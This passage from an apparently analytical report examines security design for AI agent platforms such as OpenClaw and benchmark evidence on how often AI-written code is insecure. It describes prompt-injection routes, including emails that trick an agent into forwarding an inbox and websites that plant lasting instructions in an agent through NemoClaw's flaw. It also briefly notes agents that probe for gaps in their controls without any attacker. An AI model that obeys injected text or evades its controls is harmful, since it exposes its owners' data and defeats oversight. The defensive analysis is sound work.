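*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the flaws became public a day early. Their CVE numbers appeared on forums, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its own attack. Another company then released software containing the fix before the official announcement. When the official patches came out on October 21, the PHP Foundation told everyone running PHP to update immediately (*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). Companies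 and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution.

According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That was at best partly true by the time the patches arrived. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the release. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) thinks a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Either possibility is a problem for defenders who need ten weeks to prepare a fix.

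Even so, the wave of break-ins many people expected didn't come. At the end of October, the analyst Sanabria knew of successful attacks only on researchers' decoy servers and believed that none of the publicly available attack programs worked. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Whittaker credits both the early, private distribution of patches and luck, because these flaws were unusually hard to exploit.

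The optimists can fairly count this as a success, since defenders found a dangerous pair of flaws and protected the biggest hosts first. But in November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same route. Many servers were also still running outdated versions of PHP when the first patches came out. OpenClaw's users have to install updates on their own machines, and OpenClaw has acknowledged that it found updates hard to get right.

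## The case for limiting what a flaw can reach

A fix protects only the people who install it, and nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. Some security specialists therefore want platforms on which no single flaw, and no single misled agent, can do much damage. OpenClaw's record supports their belief that some flaws will always remain. By the end of April 2026, its developers had spent months hardening the software, but by August 27 OpenClaw had published about 112 more vulnerabilities, for a total of 647.

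Limiting what a flaw can reach reduces the harm it can do, even if nobody has found it. This doesn't reduce security debt, because the flaws are still there.

### Why nobody can fully trust the model

SQL injection, in which a visitor's text runs as a database command, has the same complete fix as the photo site's flaw. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and nothing inside the model separates instructions from data.

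David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C thinks designers have to assume that a language model will stay confusable and use ordinary code to limit what it can do. One way is to reduce the model's privileges to those of the writer whenever it reads someone's text. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the privileges its owner would give a stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

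Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives users a simpler test. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Untrusted content lets the attacker give instructions, private data gives them something to steal, and outside communication lets them receive it. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. (It doesn't prevent all harm, because an agent that can't contact anyone may still be able to delete files.)

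Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. If each malicious email independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 14 would have a 51% chance of getting at least one through, and sending 50 would raise that to 92%. He lists more than a dozen AI products that researchers had attacked this way, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot. The companies fixed nearly all of these problems quickly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. This is good evidence that limiting what an attack can reach works where training the model to resist has not been enough.

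OpenClaw's developers also plan for attackers who can manipulate the model. According to OpenClaw, most agent failures happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," not because of a clever attack. Operators should therefore decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and rely on the model's own judgment last. In his reply to Agents of Chaos, an experiment in which researchers attacked OpenClaw agents whose guardrails were off, Steinberger repeated the project's basic rule that OpenClaw "is built for one trusted person per agent."

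That rule controls who gives the agent orders but not what the agent reads. An agent that serves one person and handles their email already has all three of Willison's ingredients. OpenClaw also closes reports of prompt injection as invalid unless the attack gets past a permission check, a policy or a sandbox. An email that tricks an agent into forwarding its owner's inbox may therefore not count as an OpenClaw vulnerability, and CVE tallies would then omit it.

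OpenAI describes using similar ideas to run its own persistent agents, combining trusted control services, the Codex sandbox, automatic review, a separate identity for agents, and monitoring. Its product for other companies also separates planning from execution. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, the harness sends each tool call to a sandbox and receives the result. Because OpenAI has ties to OpenClaw, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

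### The measures and the harm each one limits

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine untrusted inputs, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access in a single loop. The OpenClaw project similarly criticizes most other agent software for putting the loop, the chat connections, the credentials and the ability to run commands in one process. Running that process inside a virtual machine, a simulated separate computer, protects the rest of the real computer but not the credentials, which are still inside with the agent.

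The alternative is to keep the credentials in a gateway and run the agent's tools in a separate sandbox, as OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes. The standard sandbox has no network access, can't change its own system files and runs without administrator rights. A flawed tool can then damage the files it is working on, but it can't send them anywhere or read the gateway's credentials. An operator can weaken this protection by giving the sandbox access to more folders or services than it needs.

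Separate credentials limit how many accounts one compromised agent can use. 1Password, which sells password managers, praises a customer who moved OpenClaw off a laptop and gave it its own computer, email address and password account, "as if it were a new hire". An attacker who compromised that agent could steal only what the customer had shared with it. An organization can set up a separate agent this way for each group of people who trust one another, so that a flaw in the customer support agent doesn't expose the payroll.

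Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential is useful. Auth0, which sells login services, says that nearly all of the malicious OpenClaw skills it discusses went after the file where the agent kept its credentials. Some keys that users thought they had deleted were still in backup copies. Auth0 recommends temporary tokens that each work for one purpose, so that a token for reading a calendar can't send email. Similarly, when OpenClaw sends coding work to temporary cloud machines, it gives each machine credentials that expire after ten minutes and no lasting access to the model provider or the code repository. Ten minutes is enough time for an automated attack, so limiting what each credential can do matters as much as making it expire.

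The audit of OpenClaw found that an agent can still act after somebody withdraws its permission. Repeated permission checks limit what it can do. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* gives a small example of such checks. If a person loses permission while connecting a model account, the gateway won't send another request to the provider or save the credentials. But unlinking an account affects only new sessions, so somebody has to revoke the credential with the provider to stop existing sessions from using it. OpenClaw also ties each approval of a command to the exact request, which makes it harder to use permission for one action to carry out another.

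Keeping secrets out of prompts and logs limits the damage when a conversation leaks. OpenClaw can give the agent a placeholder instead of a password and substitute the real value only when a request leaves for a permitted service. An attacker who tricks the agent into repeating everything in its context, or who steals its transcripts, gets only the placeholder. The agent can still misuse the account, though, because it can send email without seeing the password.

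### One flaw on two platforms

In a hypothetical example, a small company's agent reads invoices that arrive by email, records them and pays suppliers. It turns each invoice into plain text with a converter written by a coding agent. Like the photo site, the converter has a flaw that makes it treat part of a file name as a command. Before anyone notices the flaw, a stranger sends an invoice that exploits it.

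On the first platform, the agent, the converter and the payment credentials are all under one user account on one machine. On the second, the converter runs in a sandbox that contains only the current invoice, and the agent can only draft entries. A separate program holds the payment credentials.

| What the stranger attempts | First platform | Second platform | Protective measure |
|---|---|---|---|
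| Read the company's passwords | Succeeds | Finds none in the sandbox | Sandbox, separate credentials |
| Send company files to another machine | Succeeds | Has no network and only one invoice to read | Sandbox |
| Use a leaked key a week later | Works until someone changes the key | Fails because the key has expired | Short-lived tokens |
| Find passwords in old conversations | Succeeds | Finds placeholders | Secrets kept out of logs |
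| Get the agent to pay a false invoice | Succeeds | Fails because the payment program checks the supplier first | Permission check at the time of payment |

The stranger can still do some harm on the second platform. The command can falsify the converter's output and put instructions in it that mislead the agent. But the worst the agent can do is draft a false entry, which someone then has to notice and delete.

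A static scanner would report the same flaw in the same way on both platforms. The second company also has a better chance of detecting the attack. David C notes that attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so a log of failed tool calls can reveal them early, but the first platform might have no failures to log.

### The protections are software too

Sandboxes and permission checks can have flaws too. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's hardened version of OpenClaw, which adds a sandbox called OpenShell. NVIDIA's *How Do I Make Sure My Claw or Long‑Running Agent Is Secure* (2026) also recommends running models locally, so that sensitive data stays on the user's own systems. In August 2026, Waqas reported in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that a mistake in NemoClaw's network configuration let malicious websites reach the local model server.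 The websites could then alter the model's templates (the fixed text that surrounds each request) and plant lasting instructions in the agent.

Running the model locally keeps data away from outside companies, but it also adds a server that somebody has to protect. The flaw is a reason to protect that server as carefully as the tools, because whoever controls the model's instructions can influence everything the agent does. Sandboxes remain useful, because one that still worked would limit what the hijacked agent could do.

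OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) reports that one of OpenClaw's own restrictions, the check that limits how agents can change the gateway's settings, also had a high-severity flaw. The check relied on a list of forbidden changes, which becomes incomplete whenever someone adds a sensitive setting and forgets to list it. That is an easy mistake to make when coding agents are adding features quickly. The developers replaced the list with a short one of permitted changes, which blocks every new setting until someone decides to allow it.

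OpenClaw's plugins run inside the gateway program itself, outside any sandbox, so a flaw in one may expose everything the gateway holds. OpenClaw's developers moved features out of the core and into plugins, which lets users remove code they don't need but doesn't contain the code they keep. The security policy of Hermes Agent, a rival platform, is stricter about what counts as protection: "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." OpenClaw's developers partly agree. They describe their approval prompts as guardrails and tell operators who need strong isolation to use sandboxes and separate machines.

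The best reply to this objection is that the protective code is a small part of the platform. A company that can't have people read everything its coding agents write might still have people review the sandbox settings, the credential store and the permission checks. Unread AI-written code is also riskiest there, because a flaw in those parts does the most harm. One mistake in a sandbox can matter more than a hundred in the tools it contains.

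A capable agent may also look for gaps without any attacker involved. After a breach involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reported that researchers doubted better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

### What the restrictions cost

Willison's rule excludes much of what people want agents for. Bowley notes in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that private data includes ordinary business records such as invoices and customer files, and that untrusted input includes customers' emails. An agent that answers customers' questions about their orders needs both, plus a way to reply. The company can have a person approve every reply, but then the agent saves less time. The company can also split the work, for example by letting the agent look up only the order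 of the customer who wrote. This takes more design work, but it is close to David C's rule and keeps most of the benefit.

Steinberger concedes that hardening OpenClaw "cost regular users features". He says most of the new restrictions protect against threats from other users, which people who run an agent alone on their own computer never face. This helps explain why OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default and runs commands without asking for approval. Its developers call this a deliberate choice for a personal assistant and supply a command that checks a setup for risky settings.

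But a person who works alone still gets email from strangers, and if most users keep the default settings, most will go without the protections in the invented example. SQL injection is a discouraging precedent, since David C says such attacks peaked around 2010 and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks before better defaults and methods made them rare. Some companies are now asking for less human approval. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that Anthropic has made auto mode, which lets its coding agent Claude Code continue with fewer interruptions, the default on several plans.

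### Shared sessions in OpenClaw 2.0

The rule of one trusted person per agent has loosened. OpenClaw's earlier guidance described a "single-user, personal-assistant model", but a later version also allows "a team whose members trust each other." OpenClaw 2.0 added sessions that several people can open, direct and hand over to one another. Each session shows who created it, who is responsible for it and who has taken part.

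OpenClaw describes these labels as "usability features, not security boundaries", so everyone still shares the agent's powers. By default, an agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can also read and search every other session on the same gateway, including other people's conversations. A malicious email to one member of a team could expose the whole team's work.

Suppose each of ten colleagues has a 2% chance per year of letting an attacker in. With ten separate gateways, attackers would reach an average of 0.2 people's data a year. With one shared gateway, there is an 18% chance that at least one person lets an attacker in, which can expose all ten people's data. The expected loss is then about 1.8 people's data a year, or nine times as much. The difference would be smaller if the colleagues already share most of their files.

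Shared sessions can be risky even among colleagues who trust each other, because their agents may read emails and web pages that nobody should trust. Labels such as "owner" and "read-only" may also lead people to expect more protection than they get. One argument for shared sessions is that colleagues who trust each other gain a lot from them and give up little. The record of who asked for what can help after an incident, administrators can restrict which sessions an agent can see, and OpenClaw tells organizations to run separate gateways for people who don't trust one another.

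Some organizations have chosen stronger separation. In *From laptop to organization*, the United Nations University describes giving each OpenClaw user a workspace with its own isolated browser and letting users supply their own keys for outside services. The university also uses a pair of agents that it says stops prompt injection from reaching those keys. David C advises caution about any product claimed to stop prompt injection, so the separate workspaces are probably more dependable.

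## How often AI-written code fails security tests

Published failure rates for AI-written code range from 27%, for the best models of October 2026 writing single functions, to 96%, for a 2025 agent adding features to large code bases. The higher figure counts code that didn't work as a failure. The choice of tasks and the method of scoring affect the rate at least as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 68% of one company's security tests in the summer of 2026, but in a study published that July, it and three rival models wrote working code without the flaw under test on only 24% to 36% of tasks.

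In an influential early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as a programmer typed. They gave Copilot unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a vulnerability, and about 40% of its completions were vulnerable. The study covered 18 CWE classes but didn't test whether the code worked.

### Veracode's scanner tests

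Veracode has since tested more than 100 models in a similar way. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks covering four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four CWE classes, with five tasks for each combination. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. The comment doesn't mention security, and both a secure and an insecure version would satisfy it. Veracode's own static scanner then checks the code.

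The four classes are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. Weak cryptography means protecting data with a method that attackers can break. Cross-site scripting means putting a visitor's text into a web page in a way that makes other visitors' browsers run it as code. Log injection means writing a visitor's text into a program's log unfiltered, which lets the visitor forge entries.

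The average pass rate hardly changed for a year. In July 2025, the first report from Veracode (2025) found flaws in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. The average was 55% in spring 2026 and 56% that summer, when GPT-5.5 led with 68% and six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. On October 29, 2026, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the weakest of the 18 models in that round scored between 44% and 50%.

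These averages combine pass rates above 80% for SQL injection and weak cryptography with pass rates below 20% for cross-site scripting and log injection. Each of the four classes supplies a quarter of the tasks, so the choice of classes largely determines the average. On the October figures, the average would be about 86% with only the two easier classes and about 15% with only the two harder ones. The average also counts log injection and SQL injection equally, although a forged log entry usually does less harm than a stolen database.

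Veracode explains the split by saying that models copy safe patterns well but trace data poorly. SQL injection has a standard fix that appears in many examples. To prevent log injection, a model has to work out which values came from a visitor, sometimes across several functions. Models did worst in Java of the four languages, and Veracode suspects this is because they learned from a lot of Java code that predates current security practices.

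### Tests that attack the program

Static scanners are unreliable, and more so in some languages than in others, so *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses attacks written by security experts instead. In each task, a model writes a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers users' requests. The 392 tasks cover 28 applications, such as a forum and an image converter, each written in 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web programs). The researchers run each program in isolation, check that it works and then attack it. They also search its database for passwords stored without proper protection.

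One of the applications is a calculator that receives a sum as text and returns the answer. The shortest way to write it is to run the text as code. This version gets every sum right and passes ordinary functional tests, as a secure version does, but it also lets a stranger run their own code on the server. A secure version has to check the text first, and the secure solutions were about 15% longer than the exploitable ones.

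In February 2025 tests of 11 models, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of programs that worked, at 60%. It ranked fourth for programs that were both correct and secure, where OpenAI's o3-mini led with 35%. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. Much stronger models have since replaced all 11, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Agents on a real platform mostly change existing code, and BaxBench doesn't test that. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human developer originally wrote each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature from the old version, asked an agent to write it again, and ran the project's functional tests along with security tests based on the ones that came with the fix. The features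 average 175 lines, in code bases that average 236,000 lines.

SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, produced working code for 57.0% of the features it was asked to build when it ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, but only 11.8% of its answers both worked and were secure. Across all the combinations of agent and model tested, that share ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. In one task, the agent had to write a password check for Django, a popular web framework. Its code checked passwords correctly but responded faster for some accounts than for others, which an attacker could use to learn which usernames exist.

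Other benchmarks, including *SecRepoBench* (2025) and *RealSec-bench* (2026), also use real code bases. *RealSec-bench* reports that automatically retrieving related code for the model improved its results only slightly and inconsistently. This may be because the retrieved code is seldom about security. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) found that context chosen to help the code work improves correctness more than security, and that insecure examples in the context make the generated code less secure. It also found that coding agents rarely search a project for security-related code.

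*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the July 2026 study, in which Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Checkmarx, which sells application security software, paid for the study but says it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions. The 200 tasks came from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short pieces of code. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose.

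### How scoring changes the rate

Suppose an agent writes 100 small web programs, of which 80 work. A static scanner flags 30: 20 working programs with real flaws, six working programs with nothing wrong and four broken programs. Someone then attacks all 100. The attacks succeed against 40 of the working programs, including the 20 with real flaws that the scanner flagged. The other 20 have missing permission checks that the scanner couldn't detect. No attack succeeds against the 20 broken programs.

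| Scoring method | Programs that pass | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static scanner, all programs | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Attacks, all programs | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Attacks, working programs only | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| Secure-and-correct rate | 40 of 100 | 40% |

All four rates are accurate for the same 100 programs. A company advertising the agent could cite 70%, and a company selling security software could say that 60% of the agent's programs failed.

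Veracode's rates are closest to the top row because its scanner checks the code and Veracode reports whether the code compiles, which is a much weaker test than whether it works. Kabanov's are closest to the bottom row. Comparing 68% with 24% to 36% therefore means comparing different kinds of score on different sets of tasks. SusVibes' results also depend on the denominator. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had a secure-and-correct rate of 11.8%, which means that 20.7% of its working answers were secure. Zhao and colleagues report this as 79.3% of working answers being insecure.

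Larger tasks also give a model more chances to fail. BaxBench tests each application for about three CWE classes on average. If a model had a 73% chance of avoiding each of three flaws, and the chances were independent, it would avoid all three 39% of the time. A model could therefore score almost twice as high on single functions as on whole programs, even if it handled each decision equally well.

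### Which tasks the researchers choose

None of these benchmarks is a random sample of programming work. Veracode chose tasks that are easy to solve insecurely. BaxBench consists of programs that anyone can contact over the internet. SusVibes is harsher still, because it includes only features whose original human-written versions fail its security tests. A low score on it therefore doesn't show that agents write worse code than people do.

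Veracode's statement that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities" doesn't follow from its tests. The tests measure how often a model writes insecure code when a task can be done either securely or insecurely. Many changes, such as correcting a label or rearranging a page, don't involve that choice.

Estimating flaws per change from a benchmark result requires knowing how often everyday changes involve decisions like these. The average model in Veracode's October tests fails 38% of the time, so it would add a flaw in about 4% of changes if one change in ten involved such a decision, and in 19% if half did. The lower figure is close to the one in 20 in the earlier arithmetic about growing debt. The share of changes that involve such decisions is probably high on an agent platform, where much of the code handles credentials, permissions or messages from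 strangers.

The four classes of flaw that Veracode tests for don't include missing permission checks, although permission errors made up many of the flaws that auditors found in OpenClaw. A model could pass all of Veracode's tests and still write a gateway that accepts commands from unauthorized users.

### Asking for secure code

Veracode leaves security out of its prompts to measure what models do by default. Vibe coders get the same default behavior when they don't think to ask for secure code.

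Asking models to write secure code helps somewhat. In BaxBench, a general reminder to follow security best practices clearly improved the three reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but did little for the others. For a few applications, including the forum, models that had mostly written insecure versions wrote almost only secure ones after the reminder, so they already had the ability to write secure code. When the prompt listed the exact vulnerabilities to avoid, security improved further, but fewer programs worked.

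SusVibes' main results already include a general reminder about security, so a missing reminder doesn't explain SWE-agent's 11.8%. The researchers also tried two stronger methods with the same agent and model.

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General security reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first picks the likely CWE classes | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the right CWE class | 55.4% | 15.1% |

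Most tasks involved only one class, but when the agent had to pick the classes itself, it chose about seven per task and still often missed the right one. Even when it was told the class, which is information few users would have, most of its working answers remained insecure.

The newer models Kabanov tested responded better to a more elaborate process. A simple reminder improved results on the SusVibes tasks by only one to eight percentage points, and telling the models to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. But requiring a threat model (an account of who might attack the code and how) before the models wrote any code raised the secure-and-correct rate to between 43% and 49%. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. Together, these steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

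Even with a plan and a second pass to check the code, the best model had no secure, working answer for 44% of the tasks. There is still some hope that AI can fix its own flaws. In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model described the right defense in its plan and then left it out of the code, and a model that knows the defense can check for it in a second pass. The extra computing may also cost less than a break-in.

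### Why a pass doesn't prove that code is secure

Exploit tests can miss flaws, so Vero and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on security. The average SusVibes task has 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests. In the invented example, if five of the 40 programs that passed every test had a flaw that the tests missed, the true secure-and-correct rate would be 35%, not 40%.

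Tests can also fail secure code. A security test written for one fix may reject a program that solves the problem another way. To avoid this, the SusVibes researchers checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended too closely on the original fix. False alarms from a scanner have the same effect and could partly explain Veracode's very low pass rate for log injection.

Some code is secure only because of something outside it. Vonk, who builds a website with Claude Code, searched the site for the flaws that Veracode tests for. Its search page uses the safe method of displaying text everywhere except in one place, where, according to a comment in the code, the search library has already made the text harmless. If a later version of the library stopped doing this, the page could become vulnerable without anyone editing it.

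When tests are built from old vulnerabilities, a model may also have seen the published fixes during training, which would make its scores too high. But Kabanov found that models reproduced even flaws whose public descriptions were older than the models, so having seen a fix evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

Veracode sells a scanner, so it also has an interest in what counts as a pass. Vonk reports that Veracode concluded from its October results that a mid-tier model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without one. That may be true, but if the same scanner finds the flaws and grades the result, the model using it is bound to do well. It would be fairer to test the code with attacks written by someone else.

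### Whether newer models do better

Newer models write far more code that works. Veracode's breakdown by CWE class shows a much smaller gain in security than its October average suggests.

| Average pass rate | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
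| Overall, as published | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Because each class has 20 tasks, the overall rate should equal the average of the four classes, which was about 49% in spring and summer and 50% in October. Vonk noticed the mismatch in October and couldn't explain it, but he found that the overall rate of 62% matches the average of the 18 models in the latest round. Most likely, the overall rate covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns also include older ones. If so, the rise from 56% to 62% compares 11 models with 18 different ones, and the breakdowns change slowly when new models improve.

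Results for individual models support this explanation. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that in an August 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60% of the cross-site scripting tests and GPT-5.5 passed 50%. Both are far above the 15% average, so the best models have made progress on this class of vulnerability even though the average is still low. Log injection remained a pronounced weakness for GPT-5.6 Sol.

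The differences between languages have changed little. Python's average pass rate was 62% in spring and 63% in summer. Java, which Veracode calls the most improved language, rose only from 29% in spring to 31% in October, while the other three languages scored between 57% and 64%.

Small differences in these scores mean little because there are so few tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 15 percentage points in Python, which is a difference of three tasks out of 20. A model with a true pass rate of 70% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 80% on a fresh set of 80 tasks, so the ranking of the top few models may be due to chance.

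The table shows each company's best result in each of three rounds. Following each company's models over time avoids comparing different mixtures of models. The October 2025 scores come from Veracode (2025), and Anthropic's summer score comes from *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026).

| Company | October 2025 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
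| OpenAI | 72% (GPT-5 Mini) | 68% (GPT-5.5) | 73% (GPT-6-Sol) |
| Anthropic | 50% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 62% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 73% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Anthropic's models improved by 23 points in a year, which is too much to be luck, while OpenAI's hardly improved. Much of the progress came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, and the best score barely rose. Veracode's October announcement called 73% a record, above a previous high of 68%, but Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier.

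Reasoning seems to have helped more than model size. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, a version without the same reasoning, scored 52%. In the summer 2026 report, reasoning models averaged 56% and others 51%, while large models were about two points ahead of small ones. Models built for coding did no better than general ones. Kabanov found that more reasoning didn't help, but this is compatible with the other results because he tested extra reasoning in models that already reason.

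Secure-and-correct rates can rise just because more answers work, even if security doesn't improve. With SWE-agent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.9% on SusVibes, roughly double the 6.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its share of working answers also doubled, though, and about 35% of each model's working answers were secure. The newer model may have solved harder tasks, which may also be harder to secure, but even on the tasks that every model solved, its answers were secure less often (21.4% across the three agents, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro).

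AI models' skill at attacking software has grown much faster than their tendency to write it securely. Veracode notes that between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own score for exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 47.9% to 73.5%, while the secure-coding score rose by two points. Companies could probably narrow this gap by training models to apply their knowledge of attacks even when nobody mentions security, and Anthropic's results suggest that a large gain within a year is possible. Veracode's series doesn't cover permission checks, and testing current models on them would provide the most useful evidence for agent platforms.

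## Whether AI-written code is less secure than human code in practice

A benchmark failure rate can't show whether AI-written code is less secure than the code people would have written instead. People also make mistakes with passwords, permissions and databases, and few benchmarks give people the same tasks. Studies that compare the two disagree, and most of the differences they report are small. Most of these studies tested tools from 2025 or earlier.

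### Experiments with programmers

Two early experiments reached different conclusions. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Everyone could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with today's agent. The other 14 had no assistant. The table shows the share of answers without security mistakes.

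| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number (in C) | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. That 7% is one person, so percentages for the group without the assistant, which was smaller, are very rough. After the researchers adjusted for experience, the overall effect of the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

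People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure on every task. Among them, those who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure ones.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little difference in security between code written with and without AI suggestions. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, and half of them received suggestions from a weaker Codex model as they typed. Three researchers then looked for flaws by hand without knowing who had written the code. The paper concluded that the assisted students' rate of severe flaws per line was at most 10% higher than the other students' rate. In the assisted group, the students themselves wrote 60% of the lines and 63% of the flaws, so the model's suggestions were about as flawed as the students' own code.

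But the assisted students also finished more functions. Their working and partly working functions contained 451 severe flaws, compared with 290 in the other group, even though the averages per function were close (2.21 and 2.09). Security debt can therefore grow simply because people produce more code.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the conflict. Most of Perry's tasks depended on one decision, such as which encryption library to use or how to build a database command. People without the assistant had to look up how to do this and could find the safe method, while many people with the assistant accepted its first answer. Severe flaws in C mostly come from small mistakes in handling memory, which students make with or without help. Perry's C task also showed no clear difference, which supports this explanation.

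The experiments also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues counted secure answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line and tested only whether the assistant made code much less secure. Both samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Newer experiments

No comparable experiment seems to have tested current coding agents. The closest repeats used chat assistants and code suggestions.

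For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) paid 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build the login and link pages of a small website. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. The researchers gave each working site one point for each of five kinds of flaw it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences weren't statistically significant, though the one between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065).

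The gains were in flaws with well-known fixes. The share of sites that stored passwords insecurely was 40% without AI and 19% with it, and the share open to SQL injection was 21% without AI and about 10% with it. Nearly every site in all three groups let a malicious web page act as a logged-in user. Veracode's tests show a similar split between flaws with standard fixes and flaws that require more thought about the particular program.

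In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to complete two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's consent. None of the programs was fully secure. Copilot slightly reduced a few kinds of mistake, but developers made most of the same mistakes with and without it, so the experiment provides little evidence about which code is more secure.

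Most participants believed their code was secure whether or not they had used Copilot, so the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found may not be limited to people who use AI. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security with Copilot, although the researchers had told everyone they would check for it. When the researchers asked Copilot to review the code, it corrected 13 of 14 outdated connection settings but fewer than half of the missing server-name checks. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 engineers using AI assistants and similarly found that they thought about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it.

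The Gmail task also shows how checking the security of only working programs, though sensible, can make Copilot look less secure than it is. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program, but without it only 10 of 22 did. The check therefore compares nearly everyone who used Copilot with the more capable half of those who didn't.

### AI-written code in public projects

Experiments use invented tasks, so other researchers have looked for flaws in AI-written code that people published. Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, collected snippets that developers had generated with Copilot and used in their projects. Mousavi and colleagues report that this research also covered two similar tools, and that about 30% of the snippets contained weaknesses, which belonged to 43 CWE classes.

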